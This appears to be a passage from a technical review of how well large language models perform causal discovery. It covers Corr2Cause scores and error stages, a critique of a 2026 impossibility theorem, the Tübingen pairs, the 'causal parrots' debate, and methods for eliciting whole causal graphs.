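Sgouritsa and colleagues came closest, but they kept the test items the same and changed only the letters and wording in PC-SubQ's subquestions and solved examples, so that these no longer matched the items. PaLM 2's F1 didn't fall with new letters and fell only slightly with new wording. This is good evidence that the model wasn't copying patterns from the examples, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on items that looked unfamiliar. PaLM 2 also solved two items with real variable names, but that is a very small sample.

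*Structured Thinking Matters* claims that its method still works when names and wording change, but gives no figures. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report no renaming test and leave testing robustness on other datasets to future work. The training data for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 may also have included some of the public items.

Both models' intermediate answers are evidence against simple recall. They included nearly perfect undirected graphs and common effects, which a model that had only memorised which claims are labelled "valid" could not have produced. A score on renamed items would still be much better evidence, and it would be easy to obtain.

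### Where the errors arise

Because the four-prompt method produces an answer at each stage, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar could score the stages separately. These are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Remove lines | Find common effects | Orient the rest | Test the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

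The two stronger models make almost all their mistakes in the last two stages. The 70B version makes mistakes from the start, and each later stage works from its faulty output. The first three columns score parts of a graph and the last scores yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure quite the same thing. One wrong arrow can also make several answers wrong, because many claims in the test concern the same graph. The fall from 0.95 to 0.84 therefore reflects both new mistakes and the effects of earlier ones.

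A model can wrongly reject the claim that A causes D indirectly if it only looks for a chain of arrows in the partly directed diagram. If A and D in the example are also independent when B and C are both fixed, the A–D line disappears, B→D←C stays, and A–B and A–C remain undirected. The diagram then has no chain of arrows from A to D, but the claim is valid because A affects D through B, C or both in all three remaining graphs. A causes both B and C in one graph, only C in another, and only B in the third.

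A model that doesn't work through the remaining graphs will miss valid claims of this kind. o3-mini missed 40 valid claims and wrongly accepted 14 invalid ones, which would fit that explanation, although it would also miss valid claims if it failed to direct some arrows. Sgouritsa and colleagues give an example of a simpler mistake at the same step, where the model inferred the correct graph but then confused an undirected line with an arrow when it tested the claim.

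Models without reasoning training tend to fail much earlier. Kadziolka asked several of them to carry out only the first stage, and counted how often the whole undirected graph was correct:

| Model | Four variables | Five variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 64% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 50% | 10% |

Having Llama explore several lines of reasoning and choose the best didn't help. Kadziolka also had the model criticise and correct its own graph in a single round, but this produced no usable results.

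To study the mistakes at this stage, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar examined about 100 problems on which Llama had made at least one error. The pairs of variables it got right appeared in 4.13 independence statements on average, and the pairs it got wrong appeared in 2.86. One statement is enough to remove a line, so the number of statements should make no difference, but Llama apparently treated repeated statements as stronger evidence. It also made more errors when a statement held many variables fixed at once.

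The 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all of these problems. Its written reasoning went over each line repeatedly, in an average of 66 small steps, and often caught mistakes. The comparison somewhat favors the reasoning model because the sample consists of problems that Llama had failed. Over the whole test, the 70B version's F1 at this stage was 0.83. Rereading the list is still a plausible reason for its advantage, since one overlooked sentence can change the whole graph.

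If the independencies are already listed, a simpler remedy is to have a program run the algorithm. Sgouritsa and colleagues also suggest this, with the language model translating the question into the program's input. The model might still mistranslate the question, but it would no longer have to direct the arrows or check every remaining graph.

### Newer models and training by reinforcement

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports the most recent Corr2Cause scores in these studies, with an F1 of 34.2 for the reasoning model GLM-5.1 and 32.8 for Qwen3-30B, both answering the question directly. These scores can't be soundly compared with o3-mini's much higher score, because Roy and Parbhoo average F1 over the six kinds of claim and use 7,524 test items, whereas Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used the standard set of 1,162.

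GLM-5.1's accuracy is also oddly low. It got 37.5% of the items right, compared with 90.1% for o3-mini with one prompt and about 85% for always answering "no" on the standard set. A model has to accept many invalid claims to score that low, so the result may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. None of these studies reports a Corr2Cause score for the leading 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is still unclear how well the best current systems do on this task.

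Reinforcement learning seems well suited to the task. It rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it solutions to imitate, and a program can generate unlimited problems with known answers. The program could also change the letters and wording every time, unlike in the 2023 training data. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both learned to reason through reinforcement learning on other kinds of problems, so their results are indirect evidence that it helps.

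*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it directly to causal questions. A language model builds a causal system as a computer program, one variable at a time, and running the program gives the correct answer to any question about the system. Many of the variables have meaningless four-letter names, so the model being trained can't rely on prior knowledge of the world. For most questions, the model is rewarded only if it predicts every variable in the system correctly, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than on Corr2Cause.

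Astorga and colleagues report gains on unseen medical content and on independent tests. But their models are given the causal system and work out its consequences, whereas Corr2Cause requires models to infer the system from its correlations, so success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use ordinary fine-tuning on 66,603 generated questions of 18 types. They present the questions as symbols, computer code and everyday stories to discourage the kind of phrase matching that the 2023 models had learned. In their first batch, 57.9% of the questions about interventions and counterfactuals could be answered without the intended reasoning, and they reduced that share before training.

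After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at judging whether two variables in a given graph are independent rose from 52.7% to 81.2%. This task uses d-separation, the rule behind the PC algorithm. On seven outside tests, including Corr2Cause, the trained models beat models trained on two rival datasets by 8.1% on average, but that average doesn't show how much Corr2Cause contributed. So neither of these projects shows whether reinforcement training on lists of correlations would produce a skill that still works when the variables are renamed.

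### Is the failure built into how models learn?

Roy and Parbhoo argue that no amount of data, scale or prompting will solve the problem. They claim to prove that fine-tuning, training on preferences and learning from examples in a prompt all share a limit that prevents a model from telling very similar causal problems apart. If they were right, the gains from step-by-step prompts would soon level off.

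The theorem concerns a simplified model. It turns a question x and a possible answer y into a vector φ(x, y), a list of numbers, and computes a score as a weighted sum of those numbers:

s(x, y) = ⟨w, φ(x, y)⟩

The weights w have a total length of at most B, and no vector is longer than κ. Two answers to the same question, y⁺ and y⁻, count as δ-similar if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is at least 1 − δ. The theorem then states that

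s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ).

When B and κ are both 1, the scores can differ by at most 0.2 if δ is 0.02, and by at most 0.02 if δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² as the number of variables d grows, because the list of correlations gets longer while the two answers differ only in their last few words. To keep the scores a fixed distance apart as d grows, the weights would have to grow without limit.

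The proof has a gap. It bounds the squared distance between the two vectors by (a − b)² + 2δab, where a and b are their lengths, and then replaces this with 2κ²δ. That step works if the vectors are equally long, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose both vectors point in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 0.5. Then δ is zero, so the theorem implies that the scores are equal, but with a weight of 1 they are 1 and 0.5. Assuming equal lengths would repair the theorem, and its other problems are more serious.

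A more important assumption is that φ stays almost fixed during training. In this "lazy regime", training changes how the network weights its features but hardly changes the features themselves. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that a network has to leave this regime to learn new representations, and that leaving it might remove the limit. The theorem therefore can't show that the failure is unavoidable for a model whose features change during training.

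Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem limits the size of the difference between two scores, not how often the correct answer scores higher. A difference of 0.02 identifies the correct answer as well as a difference of 0.2 does, unless noise obscures it. The theorem also doesn't rely on causality. Any yes-or-no question about a long document produces two texts that differ only in the final word, so the same argument would show that language models can't reliably tell whether a long report mentions Geneva. Since they can, at least one of the assumptions must fail for real models.

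Roy and Parbhoo motivate the theorem with a mistaken example. They correctly note that the chain V1→V2→V3 and the common cause V1←V2→V3 give the same list of correlations, but they say that the two require opposite labels. The two graphs belong to the same equivalence class, and Corr2Cause labels a claim valid only if it holds in every graph of the class. The same list with the same claim therefore always has the same label, whichever of the two graphs produced the list. Roy and Parbhoo also say that the graphs in question are not equivalent, which is false of this pair.

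Their proposed method, A-CBO, has the same problem. The language model suggests candidate graphs and then answers simple questions, such as whether V3 would change if someone set the value of V1. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph, for up to 20 rounds. The proof that this finds the true graph assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time. But the right answer to the example question is yes for the chain and no for the common cause, and both have the same list of correlations, so a model given only that list can't determine which answer is right.

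Roy and Parbhoo nevertheless report that A-CBO raised GLM-5.1's F1 on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2. It's hard to see how the published algorithm could achieve this, because it returns a single graph, and many claims are true in one graph of a class even though the test labels them invalid. If it settled on the chain, it would accept that V1 directly causes V2. The paper also gives the accuracy for this result as 97.1% in one table and 94.1% in another, so the result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

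The evidence on larger graphs comes from a new test, Extended Corr2Cause, with 18,000 items on graphs of 7 to 24 variables. According to Roy and Parbhoo's description, every claim in it is invalid. A program that always answers "no" would therefore score 100%, while the best system in the paper, A-CBO with GLM-5.1, averaged 83.2% or 86.0%, depending on the table. The paper also reports F1 scores for this test, but an F1 for valid claims is meaningless when the test contains none.

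The same design could explain why the fine-tuned models did so badly. Their accuracy fell from 69.7% on the smallest of these graphs to 35.1% on the largest, which Roy and Parbhoo take as confirmation of the theorem. But according to the paper, 16% of claims in the whole dataset are valid at seven variables and 46% at eighteen or more. A model that learned from such data would accept more claims as the graphs grew, and on a test with only invalid claims, every acceptance is an error. Accuracy would then fall with graph size even if the model's ability to distinguish valid from invalid claims stayed the same.

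Part of Roy and Parbhoo's intuition fits the other results. When one sentence in a long list decides the answer, a model can easily overlook it, as Llama did with pairs of variables that appeared in few independence statements. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled that stage almost perfectly on graphs of up to six variables, so not all language models have this difficulty. Finding out whether they could still do it with 24 variables would require a test with both valid and invalid claims.

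## Can models tell which of two things causes the other?

In a pairwise test, a model must choose which of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. Some versions also accept "neither". Unlike Corr2Cause, a pairwise test usually supplies only the variables' real names. Several early models chose the right direction about four times in five. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they could draw a causal graph, because every pair in that test had a causal link, so the test didn't measure whether models could recognize pairs without one.

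### The Tübingen pairs

The best-known collection is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which Joris Mooij and colleagues published in 2016. It contains real measurements for 108 pairs of variables from 37 sources. The compilers wanted to test statistical methods that use only two columns of numbers to infer which column is the cause.

It is hard to tell whether A causes B or B causes A, because A→B and B→A belong to the same equivalence class. Statistical methods therefore use finer features of the data than correlation. LiNGAM, for example, assumes that the effect is a straight-line function of the cause plus independent noise that doesn't follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).

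Suppose X is a coin flip worth 1 or −1, and Y is the sum of X and a second, independent flip. Predicting Y from X leaves an error equal to the second flip, which is independent of X. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y, which is evidence that Y isn't the cause. If X and the noise added to it were both normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the method couldn't identify the cause.

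A language model that sees the names can answer "altitude" without any measurements, because it was trained on text explaining that air gets colder higher up. Ma's (2024) survey, *Causal Inference with Large Language Model*, tabulates the early scores on the Tübingen pairs. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 got 50% right, the same as a coin flip. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 reached 79% and 82%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 81%. The table has no score for GPT-4. Ma also reports that models given the names outperformed the best statistical methods on these pairs, although the two groups were solving different problems.

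With 108 pairs, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so the differences among the three best models are too small to rank them. Each source also supplies about three pairs on average, so a model that knows one fact may get several related pairs right.

The reference answers are uncertain too. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) quote the compilers' warning that not every answer is guaranteed. They also pick out a pair in which X is the week of measurement, from 1 to 14, and Y is the protein content of a cow's milk that week. They consider a high score on such pairs meaningless.

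The milk example shows that some pairs are easy even for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Milk can't change the date, so the week must be the cause if either variable is. But working this out takes a little reasoning about what the names mean, so the example doesn't show that a model must be repeating something it has read.

### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević and colleagues tried to explain how a language model could answer causal questions at all. Observational data can't settle a causal question without further assumptions, and a model's training consists of passively observing text, so more data of the same kind shouldn't help. They argue that text, unlike a table of measurements, often states the causal assumptions outright.

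They illustrate this with a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head, which they attribute to national wealth. In a simplified version, half of all countries are wealthy. A wealthy country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, an even chance of having many laureates. A poor country does neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate do.

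Figures on chocolate and laureates alone can't show whether the chance of many laureates would stay at a quarter or rise to a half if a government made everyone eat more chocolate. A model that had read that wealth causes both could correctly answer that the chance would stay at a quarter, without analysing the figures.

From this, Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They call such models "causal parrots". By their own account, a proof would need to do three things:

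- identify where the causal facts in the training text came from;
- show that those facts are the answers with the lowest training error;
- show that models do give those answers.

They consider the first two infeasible or extremely difficult, and their experiments address only the third. The conjecture is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

A program can get a causal arrow right by matching stored statements, without any causal reasoning. Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and added the same pairs with cause and effect swapped. Their program predicted an arrow whenever the most similar stored sentence was an original instead of a swapped one. They tested the arrow from driving style to remaining fuel with five wordings. For four of them, the most similar sentence was "driving causes lack of fuel" or something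 close to it, so the program correctly predicted an arrow. For the fifth, it was the swapped "lack of fuel causes driving", so the program predicted no arrow. The program did better than GPT-3 on some small graphs whose facts were in the database, but this doesn't show that language models work the same way.

### Is a recalled answer worth less?

A recalled answer is still useful if it's correct. People also mostly recall that mountains are cold instead of checking temperature records. Ma considers access to expert knowledge in text a main benefit of language models because it reduces the need to consult human experts.

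Zečević and colleagues concede much of this. They call a model causal with respect to a question if it can supply the right fact, wherever that fact came from. By that definition, a model that only repeats a correct sentence qualifies. Their stronger claim, that language models "cannot be causal", must then concern questions whose answers nobody has written down.

Their better objection is about reliability. A model trained to predict text learns the false causal claims in it as well as the true ones, and may fail to retrieve what it has learned. GPT-3's training text almost certainly described the relationship between altitude and temperature many times. Yet when they tested GPT-3 on this pair with five wordings of the question, the published averages imply that it gave the right arrow with one wording and no link with the other four.

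The two views imply different places to look for errors in a diagram. If models only repeat text, their arrows should be most reliable for relationships that many sources describe correctly, poor for new subjects, and wrong where a popular belief is wrong. If models can also reason from what the variables are, they should do well on some pairs that no text mentions. The clearest test would use relationships that experiments established after the model's training ended, including some surprising ones. Showing that a model has memorised a published graph requires other tests.

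Zečević and colleagues asked models six questions about short causal chains among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all six correctly, while GPT-3 answered none correctly. No training text could have contained these facts, so if the conjecture means that the model has seen the particular fact, it can't be true of every causal answer. A weaker version, in which the model has learned a general sentence pattern, might still be true. The questions stated the links in the chain, so they tested reasoning from given causes rather than discovering new ones.

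Cai, Liu and Song (2024), in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much the variable names and the data each contribute to models' answers. They used nine datasets with 4 to 12 variables and asked models for all the causal arrows between them. In some runs they removed the data. In others they replaced the names with made-up words such as "bryoto" and "nienet", or rearranged the numbers so that the data fitted a graph with the causal order reversed. The figures below are GPT-4 Turbo's F1 scores, averaged here over the nine datasets.

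| What the model received | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Real names and data | 0.69 |
| Real names, no data | 0.70 |
| Made-up names and data | 0.24 |
| Made-up names, no data | 0.25 |
| Real names, reversed data (scored against the original graph) | 0.67 |

GPT-4 Turbo based its answers on the variable names and gave nearly the same ones when the data pointed the other way. This fits the parrot view and a model that reasons about what the names mean equally well, but it rules out the idea that GPT-4 Turbo was analysing the data.

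### Raw data and the comparison with LiNGAM

Cai and colleagues also tested whether models could find the direction between two variables from data, as the Tübingen pairs originally required. They simulated data that met LiNGAM's assumptions, gave the models the numbers together with the variable names, and ran LiNGAM on the same data. In a second version, the prompt also described a simplified LiNGAM procedure. These are average accuracies over the nine datasets, calculated from the published scores:

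| Method | Data and names | With LiNGAM instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Claude 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.21 |

LiNGAM's perfect score is no surprise, because the simulation guaranteed the conditions under which it works. Real data seldom meet them so neatly.

The models' scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 scored below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, which suggests they were not guessing at random. The paper's worked example suggests why. For data on family heights, the simulation generated the father's height from the child's, so a model that used its knowledge of inheritance to answer that the father's height affects the child's would be marked wrong. Claude 2 scored 0 on this dataset and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. If the other eight simulations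 also contradicted common sense, the low scores show again that the models relied on variable names, but not that they were wrong about the world.

The instructions also contained an error. They called for fitting a straight line in each direction and checking whether the leftover error correlates with the predictor, but with ordinary regression it never does, in either direction. In the coin-flip example, the error in predicting X has zero correlation with Y even though its size depends on Y. LiNGAM needs a stronger test, which checks whether the error is independent of the predictor, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would still have found no direction. The prompt also required models to reply with only the causal pairs, which left no room for calculation. Today a model with a programming tool could run LiNGAM itself.

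In one experiment, the prompts included LiNGAM's output and rules for reading it. GPT-4 gave the right answer in 98% of cases when the output favoured one direction, but in only 44% when it favoured the other. Cai and colleagues explain that the second direction was counterintuitive, and that GPT-4 relied on its own knowledge instead. So a researcher who shows a model a surprising statistical result may get the conventional answer back. After fine-tuning on 1,200 such prompts, a small model, Mistral-7B, followed the output every time in both cases. Ma lists overall scores from this experiment under pairwise discovery, but they aren't comparable with the Tübingen scores, where the models saw only the variables' names.

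### A test that allows "neither"

*ACCESS* (Vo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) built a larger test from everyday events in children's stories. It covers 725 general events, such as "a person falls" and "a person feels pain", with 1,494 causal relations among them. The model sees two events without a story and has to rely on common sense. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate task, finding causal pairs that a text states outright.

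One event counts as a cause of another if the second follows directly, with at most a rare event in between, and would not commonly happen without the first. Candidate pairs came from the stories' existing causal notes and from running the PC algorithm on how often events occur together. Three people then judged each pair, first without the stories, and the majority label was used. They accepted only 39.6% of the candidates from the notes, so many links that make sense inside a story don't hold in general. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so no model could be expected to match every label.

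To test the models, Vo and colleagues added 1,000 random pairs as examples of "no causal relation", so there were three possible answers. The scores below are averages over the three answers, each counted equally.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.705 | 0.581 | 0.559 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.384 | 0.364 | 0.326 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.376 | 0.359 | 0.316 |
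| Random answers | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

Two of the four models scored no better on F1 than random answers. GPT-4o-mini did clearly better, but on average it found only 58% of the pairs that belonged under each answer. Its F1 is also lower than the 0.64 or so that its average precision and recall would give if they were balanced, so it gave some of the three answers too often and others too rarely.

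All four are small models from 2024 or earlier, so larger and newer ones may do much better. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's score and the 81% on the Tübingen pairs can't be attributed to the extra answer alone, because the models, subjects and measures all differ. The random pairs were probably also the easy part of the test, because two events picked at random from 725 are usually unrelated. The difficult cases in a real graph are variables that are related but have no direct arrow between them.

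### Why a forced choice flatters the model

Someone drawing a causal graph has to decide whether an arrow exists before choosing its direction. A test that offers only two directions skips the first decision, because both options imply that an arrow exists. In the coffee example, the reference graph has no arrow between coffee and lung cancer, so a model that must choose a direction will be wrong either way.

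Models do seem to find it harder to judge whether a link exists. Ma's tables include two sets of common-sense questions, COPA and E-CARE, each in two formats. In one format, the model picks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. In the other, it answers yes or no to whether a causal relation exists. On COPA, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 92% right when choosing between events but 66% on the yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 got 90% and 80%. On E-CARE, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 80% and 66%, and GPT-4 got 74% and 68%. This is indirect evidence about the Tübingen pairs, because the models chose between events instead of directions.

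Small error rates matter more in a real graph because most pairs of events have no arrow between them. The 725 events in ACCESS form 262,450 possible pairs, and only about one in 176 has an arrow in the reference graph, compared with three in five of the pairs in the model test. A model that wrongly drew an arrow for 5% of the pairs that have none would add about 13,000 false arrows to at most 1,494 true ones.

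A model that gets every causal direction right can still produce false arrows if it draws one for each indirect cause. Suppose six variables form a single chain, A→B→C→D→E→F. The chain has five arrows, but the variables form 15 pairs, and in every pair the earlier variable causes the later one. A model that answered all 15 questions correctly and drew an arrow for each would have ten false arrows. Its precision would be 0.33 and its SHD 10, compared with 5 for an empty graph. Adding "neither" as an answer doesn't solve this, because A does cause F. The model needs a further option, "only through another variable", and the question has to list the other variables in the graph, because whether the knob of the gas grill causes the flame directly depends on which other variables are included.

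The 15-arrow graph still contains every true arrow and no loops, so by Peters and Bühlmann's result, an analyst with enough data could use it to estimate every effect correctly. Its arrows also put the variables in causal order, so with good data and no hidden common causes, a statistical procedure could remove the ten surplus arrows.

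## How accurate are whole graphs drawn from domain knowledge?

Someone drawing a causal graph usually starts with a list of variables, and a language model can propose the arrows from what it knows about the subject. Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, made an early attempt with OpenAI's GPT-3 and four small medical graphs. For each possible arrow, GPT-3 scored two sentences, one implying that the arrow exists and one implying that it doesn't, and the higher score counted as its answer. Long and colleagues then repeated the test with an authority named at the start of each sentence, as in "According to medical doctors". These are the shares of correct answers:

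| Graph | No authority | Medical doctors | Medical studies | Big Pharma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cancer | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Obesity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Mentioning doctors raised the number of correct answers from two to five out of six on the alcohol graph, but lowered it from eight to four out of twelve on the diabetes graph. The best verb also varied by graph. "Increases the risk of" beat "causes" on three graphs, while "increases the likelihood" did best on alcohol. More specific variable names sometimes helped ("excessive alcohol consumption") and sometimes hurt ("smoking 100 cigarettes a day").

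Each graph has so few answers that small differences in score mean little. The paper gives both 0.75 and 0.67 for what appears to be the same obesity test, a difference of one answer. Long and colleagues took 50% as the score for random guessing, and they found the results encouraging because at least one wording scored well above that on every graph. But a program that never drew an arrow would also score at least 50%, because a graph without loops has an arrow in at most one direction between any two variables. Choosing the best wording also requires the correct graph, which someone drawing a new graph doesn't have.

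### Three ways to ask

Long and colleagues asked about one possible arrow at a time. Later researchers have mostly asked about each pair of variables once, worked outward from the root causes, or asked for the whole graph in a single question. Some have also asked about every group of three variables. The number of questions grows very differently with the number of variables, n:

| Method | Questions | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 221 |
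|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 1,225 | 24,310 |
| Every group of three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 120 | 19,600 | 1,774,630 |
| Outward from root causes | at most n + 1 | 11 | 51 | 222 |
| Whole graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the model is asked about every pair of variables, it chooses between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "neither" without seeing its other answers. Three sensible answers can therefore form a loop. For example, exercise improves sleep, better sleep improves mood, and people in a better mood exercise more, but a graph without loops can include only two of those arrows.

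Pairwise questions also produce shortcut arrows from indirect causes, like the ten surplus arrows in the six-variable chain. In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the option "Changing A causes a change in B", which is also true of indirect causes. One test graph, Asia, was a teaching example about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. In 18 of its 28 pairs of variables, one causes the other directly or indirectly, so a model that answered every question correctly as worded would draw 18 arrows. GPT-4 drew 20, and its F1 of 0.50 implies that seven were in the reference graph and 13 were not.

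The choice of verb still mattered for models newer than GPT-3. In *CausalBN-Bench*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models, the newest of them GPT-4 Turbo, about pairs of variables from published graphs with up to 109 variables. When they replaced "Does A cause B?" with "Does A influence B?", the average structural Hamming distance (SHD) of the three OpenAI models rose from 179 to 611. Models are probably even more likely to say yes for indirect causes when the question uses "influence" instead of "cause". Clearer variable names generally helped, for example "Visiting to Asia" instead of "Asia", which a model might take to mean the continent.

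**Outward from root causes.** Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed this method, a breadth-first search, to avoid asking about every pair. It has three steps:

1. The model names the variables that no other variable affects, and these form a queue.
2. For the first variable in the queue, the model sees the arrows drawn so far and lists everything that this variable causes.
3. A program adds the new arrows, leaving out any that would close a loop, and puts newly reached variables at the end of the queue. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the queue is empty.

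The gas grill example shows how an early mistake leads to later ones. Suppose the model lists the knob as the only root cause and omits the igniter. The search then goes from the knob to the gas level, the flame and the meat. It never reaches the igniter, so the model never lists the igniter's effects, and the graph is missing the arrow from igniter to flame.

Or suppose the model lists the meat as a root cause and then answers that it causes the flame, because people light a grill when they have meat to cook. When the search reaches the flame, the program rejects the correct arrow from flame to meat because it would close a loop. The check always keeps the earlier arrow, even if it is wrong. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that GPT-4 often proposed arrows that closed loops, even though it could see the graph built so far.

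On Asia, the search drew seven arrows, all correct. On a graph of nerve pain with 221 variables and 770 arrows, where pairwise questions were impractical, it drew 331 arrows with an F1 of 0.35. That implies about 190 were correct, so the search found only about a quarter of the true arrows. A third graph, of heart disease in newborns, should have allowed a comparison of the two methods at a medium size. But the published results for the two methods are identical in two of the three settings, including the number of arrows, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

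**Asking for the whole graph at once** means giving the model every variable and having it list all the arrows in one answer. Having the possible mediators in view can help the model leave out direct arrows where one variable affects another only through a mediator. But the model has to decide on every pair at once, the arrows can still form loops, and with many variables the list can exceed the model's output limit.

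### Which method works best

*CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) compared the single question, which Jiralerspong and colleagues didn't test, with the other methods. It used 35 published graphs, 14 from public collections and 21 from academic papers. The median graph has 16 variables and 21 arrows. Every method received the same information: the graph's purpose, its field and an unambiguous name for each variable.

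Babakov and colleagues also tried three variations on the single question. In the first, the model reviewed its own graph and removed arrows it judged wrong. In the second, it answered as three different experts, and only arrows with a majority of the votes were kept. In the third, they used a model fine-tuned on the other graphs in the collection.

The table gives GPT-4o's SHD divided by the number of true arrows, with a reversed arrow counted as two errors. An empty graph scores 1, so any score above 1 is worse than drawing no arrows. The pairwise and three-variable methods were run only on the smallest graphs because of their cost.

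| Method | Up to 10 variables | Up to 50 | All graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1.67 | – | – |
| Every group of three | 2.02 | – | – |
| Outward from root causes | 1.16 | 1.66 | – |
| Whole graph, one question | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| One question, then self-review | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Three experts and a vote | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned, one question | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Asking for the whole graph at once was clearly better than asking for it in pieces. With GPT-4o, the four whole-graph methods did not differ statistically significantly across all the graphs, so the extra steps brought no reliable gain. They did help the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose score (lower is better) fell from 2.21 with one question to 1.29 with self-review and 1.09 with three experts. An empty graph would still have scored better than all of these.

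The methods also make different kinds of error. On the smallest graphs, for every 10 true arrows in the reference, GPT-4o's pairwise answers produced about 8 true arrows and 15 false ones, while the single question produced about 6 true arrows and 3 false ones. The single-question graph scores much better on SHD. Someone who plans to check every arrow might still prefer the pairwise graph, because false arrows are easier to correct than missing ones.

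Babakov and colleagues suggest that a model asked about only two or three variables overrates the link between them and ignores the rest of the graph. Shortcut arrows are a simpler explanation, because the pairwise prompt asked only whether a causal relationship exists, not whether it is direct. Counting how many of the false arrows were shortcuts would help separate the two explanations. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a basic version of the pairwise method.

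Even the best method did poorly on larger graphs. Over the whole collection, the single-question method missed 68% of the true arrows and produced about as many false arrows as true ones. Results on the small graphs may also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because GPT-4o appeared to have memorised a few of those graphs.

### Larger graphs

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, reran the breadth-first search with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also asked it for the whole graph in one question that included the correlations between the variables, calculated from simulated data. F1 is in percent, and SHD counts a reversed edge as one error.

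| Graph | Variables | True arrows | Search: F1 | One question: F1 | Search: SHD | One question: SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 73 | 75 | 25 | 23 |
| Water | 32 | 66 | 52 | 54 | 54 | 42 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 49 | 80 | 44 | 16 |
| Barley | 48 | 84 | 28 | 46 | 121 | 78 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 112 | 23 | 58 | 147 | 78 |

On the two largest graphs, the search did worse than an empty graph. Peng and colleagues point out that the procedure never corrects a wrong root cause or arrow, and such a mistake can spread further in a larger graph. The single question did about as well as the search on the first three graphs and much better on the other three. Some of that advantage may come from the correlations, but GPT-4o also did better with the single question when it had no data.

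Some graphs are harder for reasons other than size. The single question scored higher on Win95pts, which concerns computer troubleshooting, than on Barley or Water, although Win95pts has more variables. In its graph for Water, 99% of the arrows were correct, but only 37% of the true arrows appeared. A reader who spot-checked the arrows in that graph would find almost no errors and could easily overlook the missing ones.

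Peng and colleagues also built a new graph of 15 variables about airport delays, which no model could have memorised from an earlier publication. The search reached an F1 of 78% on this graph, and the single question reached 89%. So the models can draw a fairly good graph of a familiar subject without having seen the published answer, at least at this size.

The choice of model made a large difference. On Barley, the search produced a graph with an SHD of 100 when it used the small model Qwen3-8B, and 459 when it used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The smaller model's SHD may be lower only because it drew fewer arrows, since an empty graph would have scored 84.

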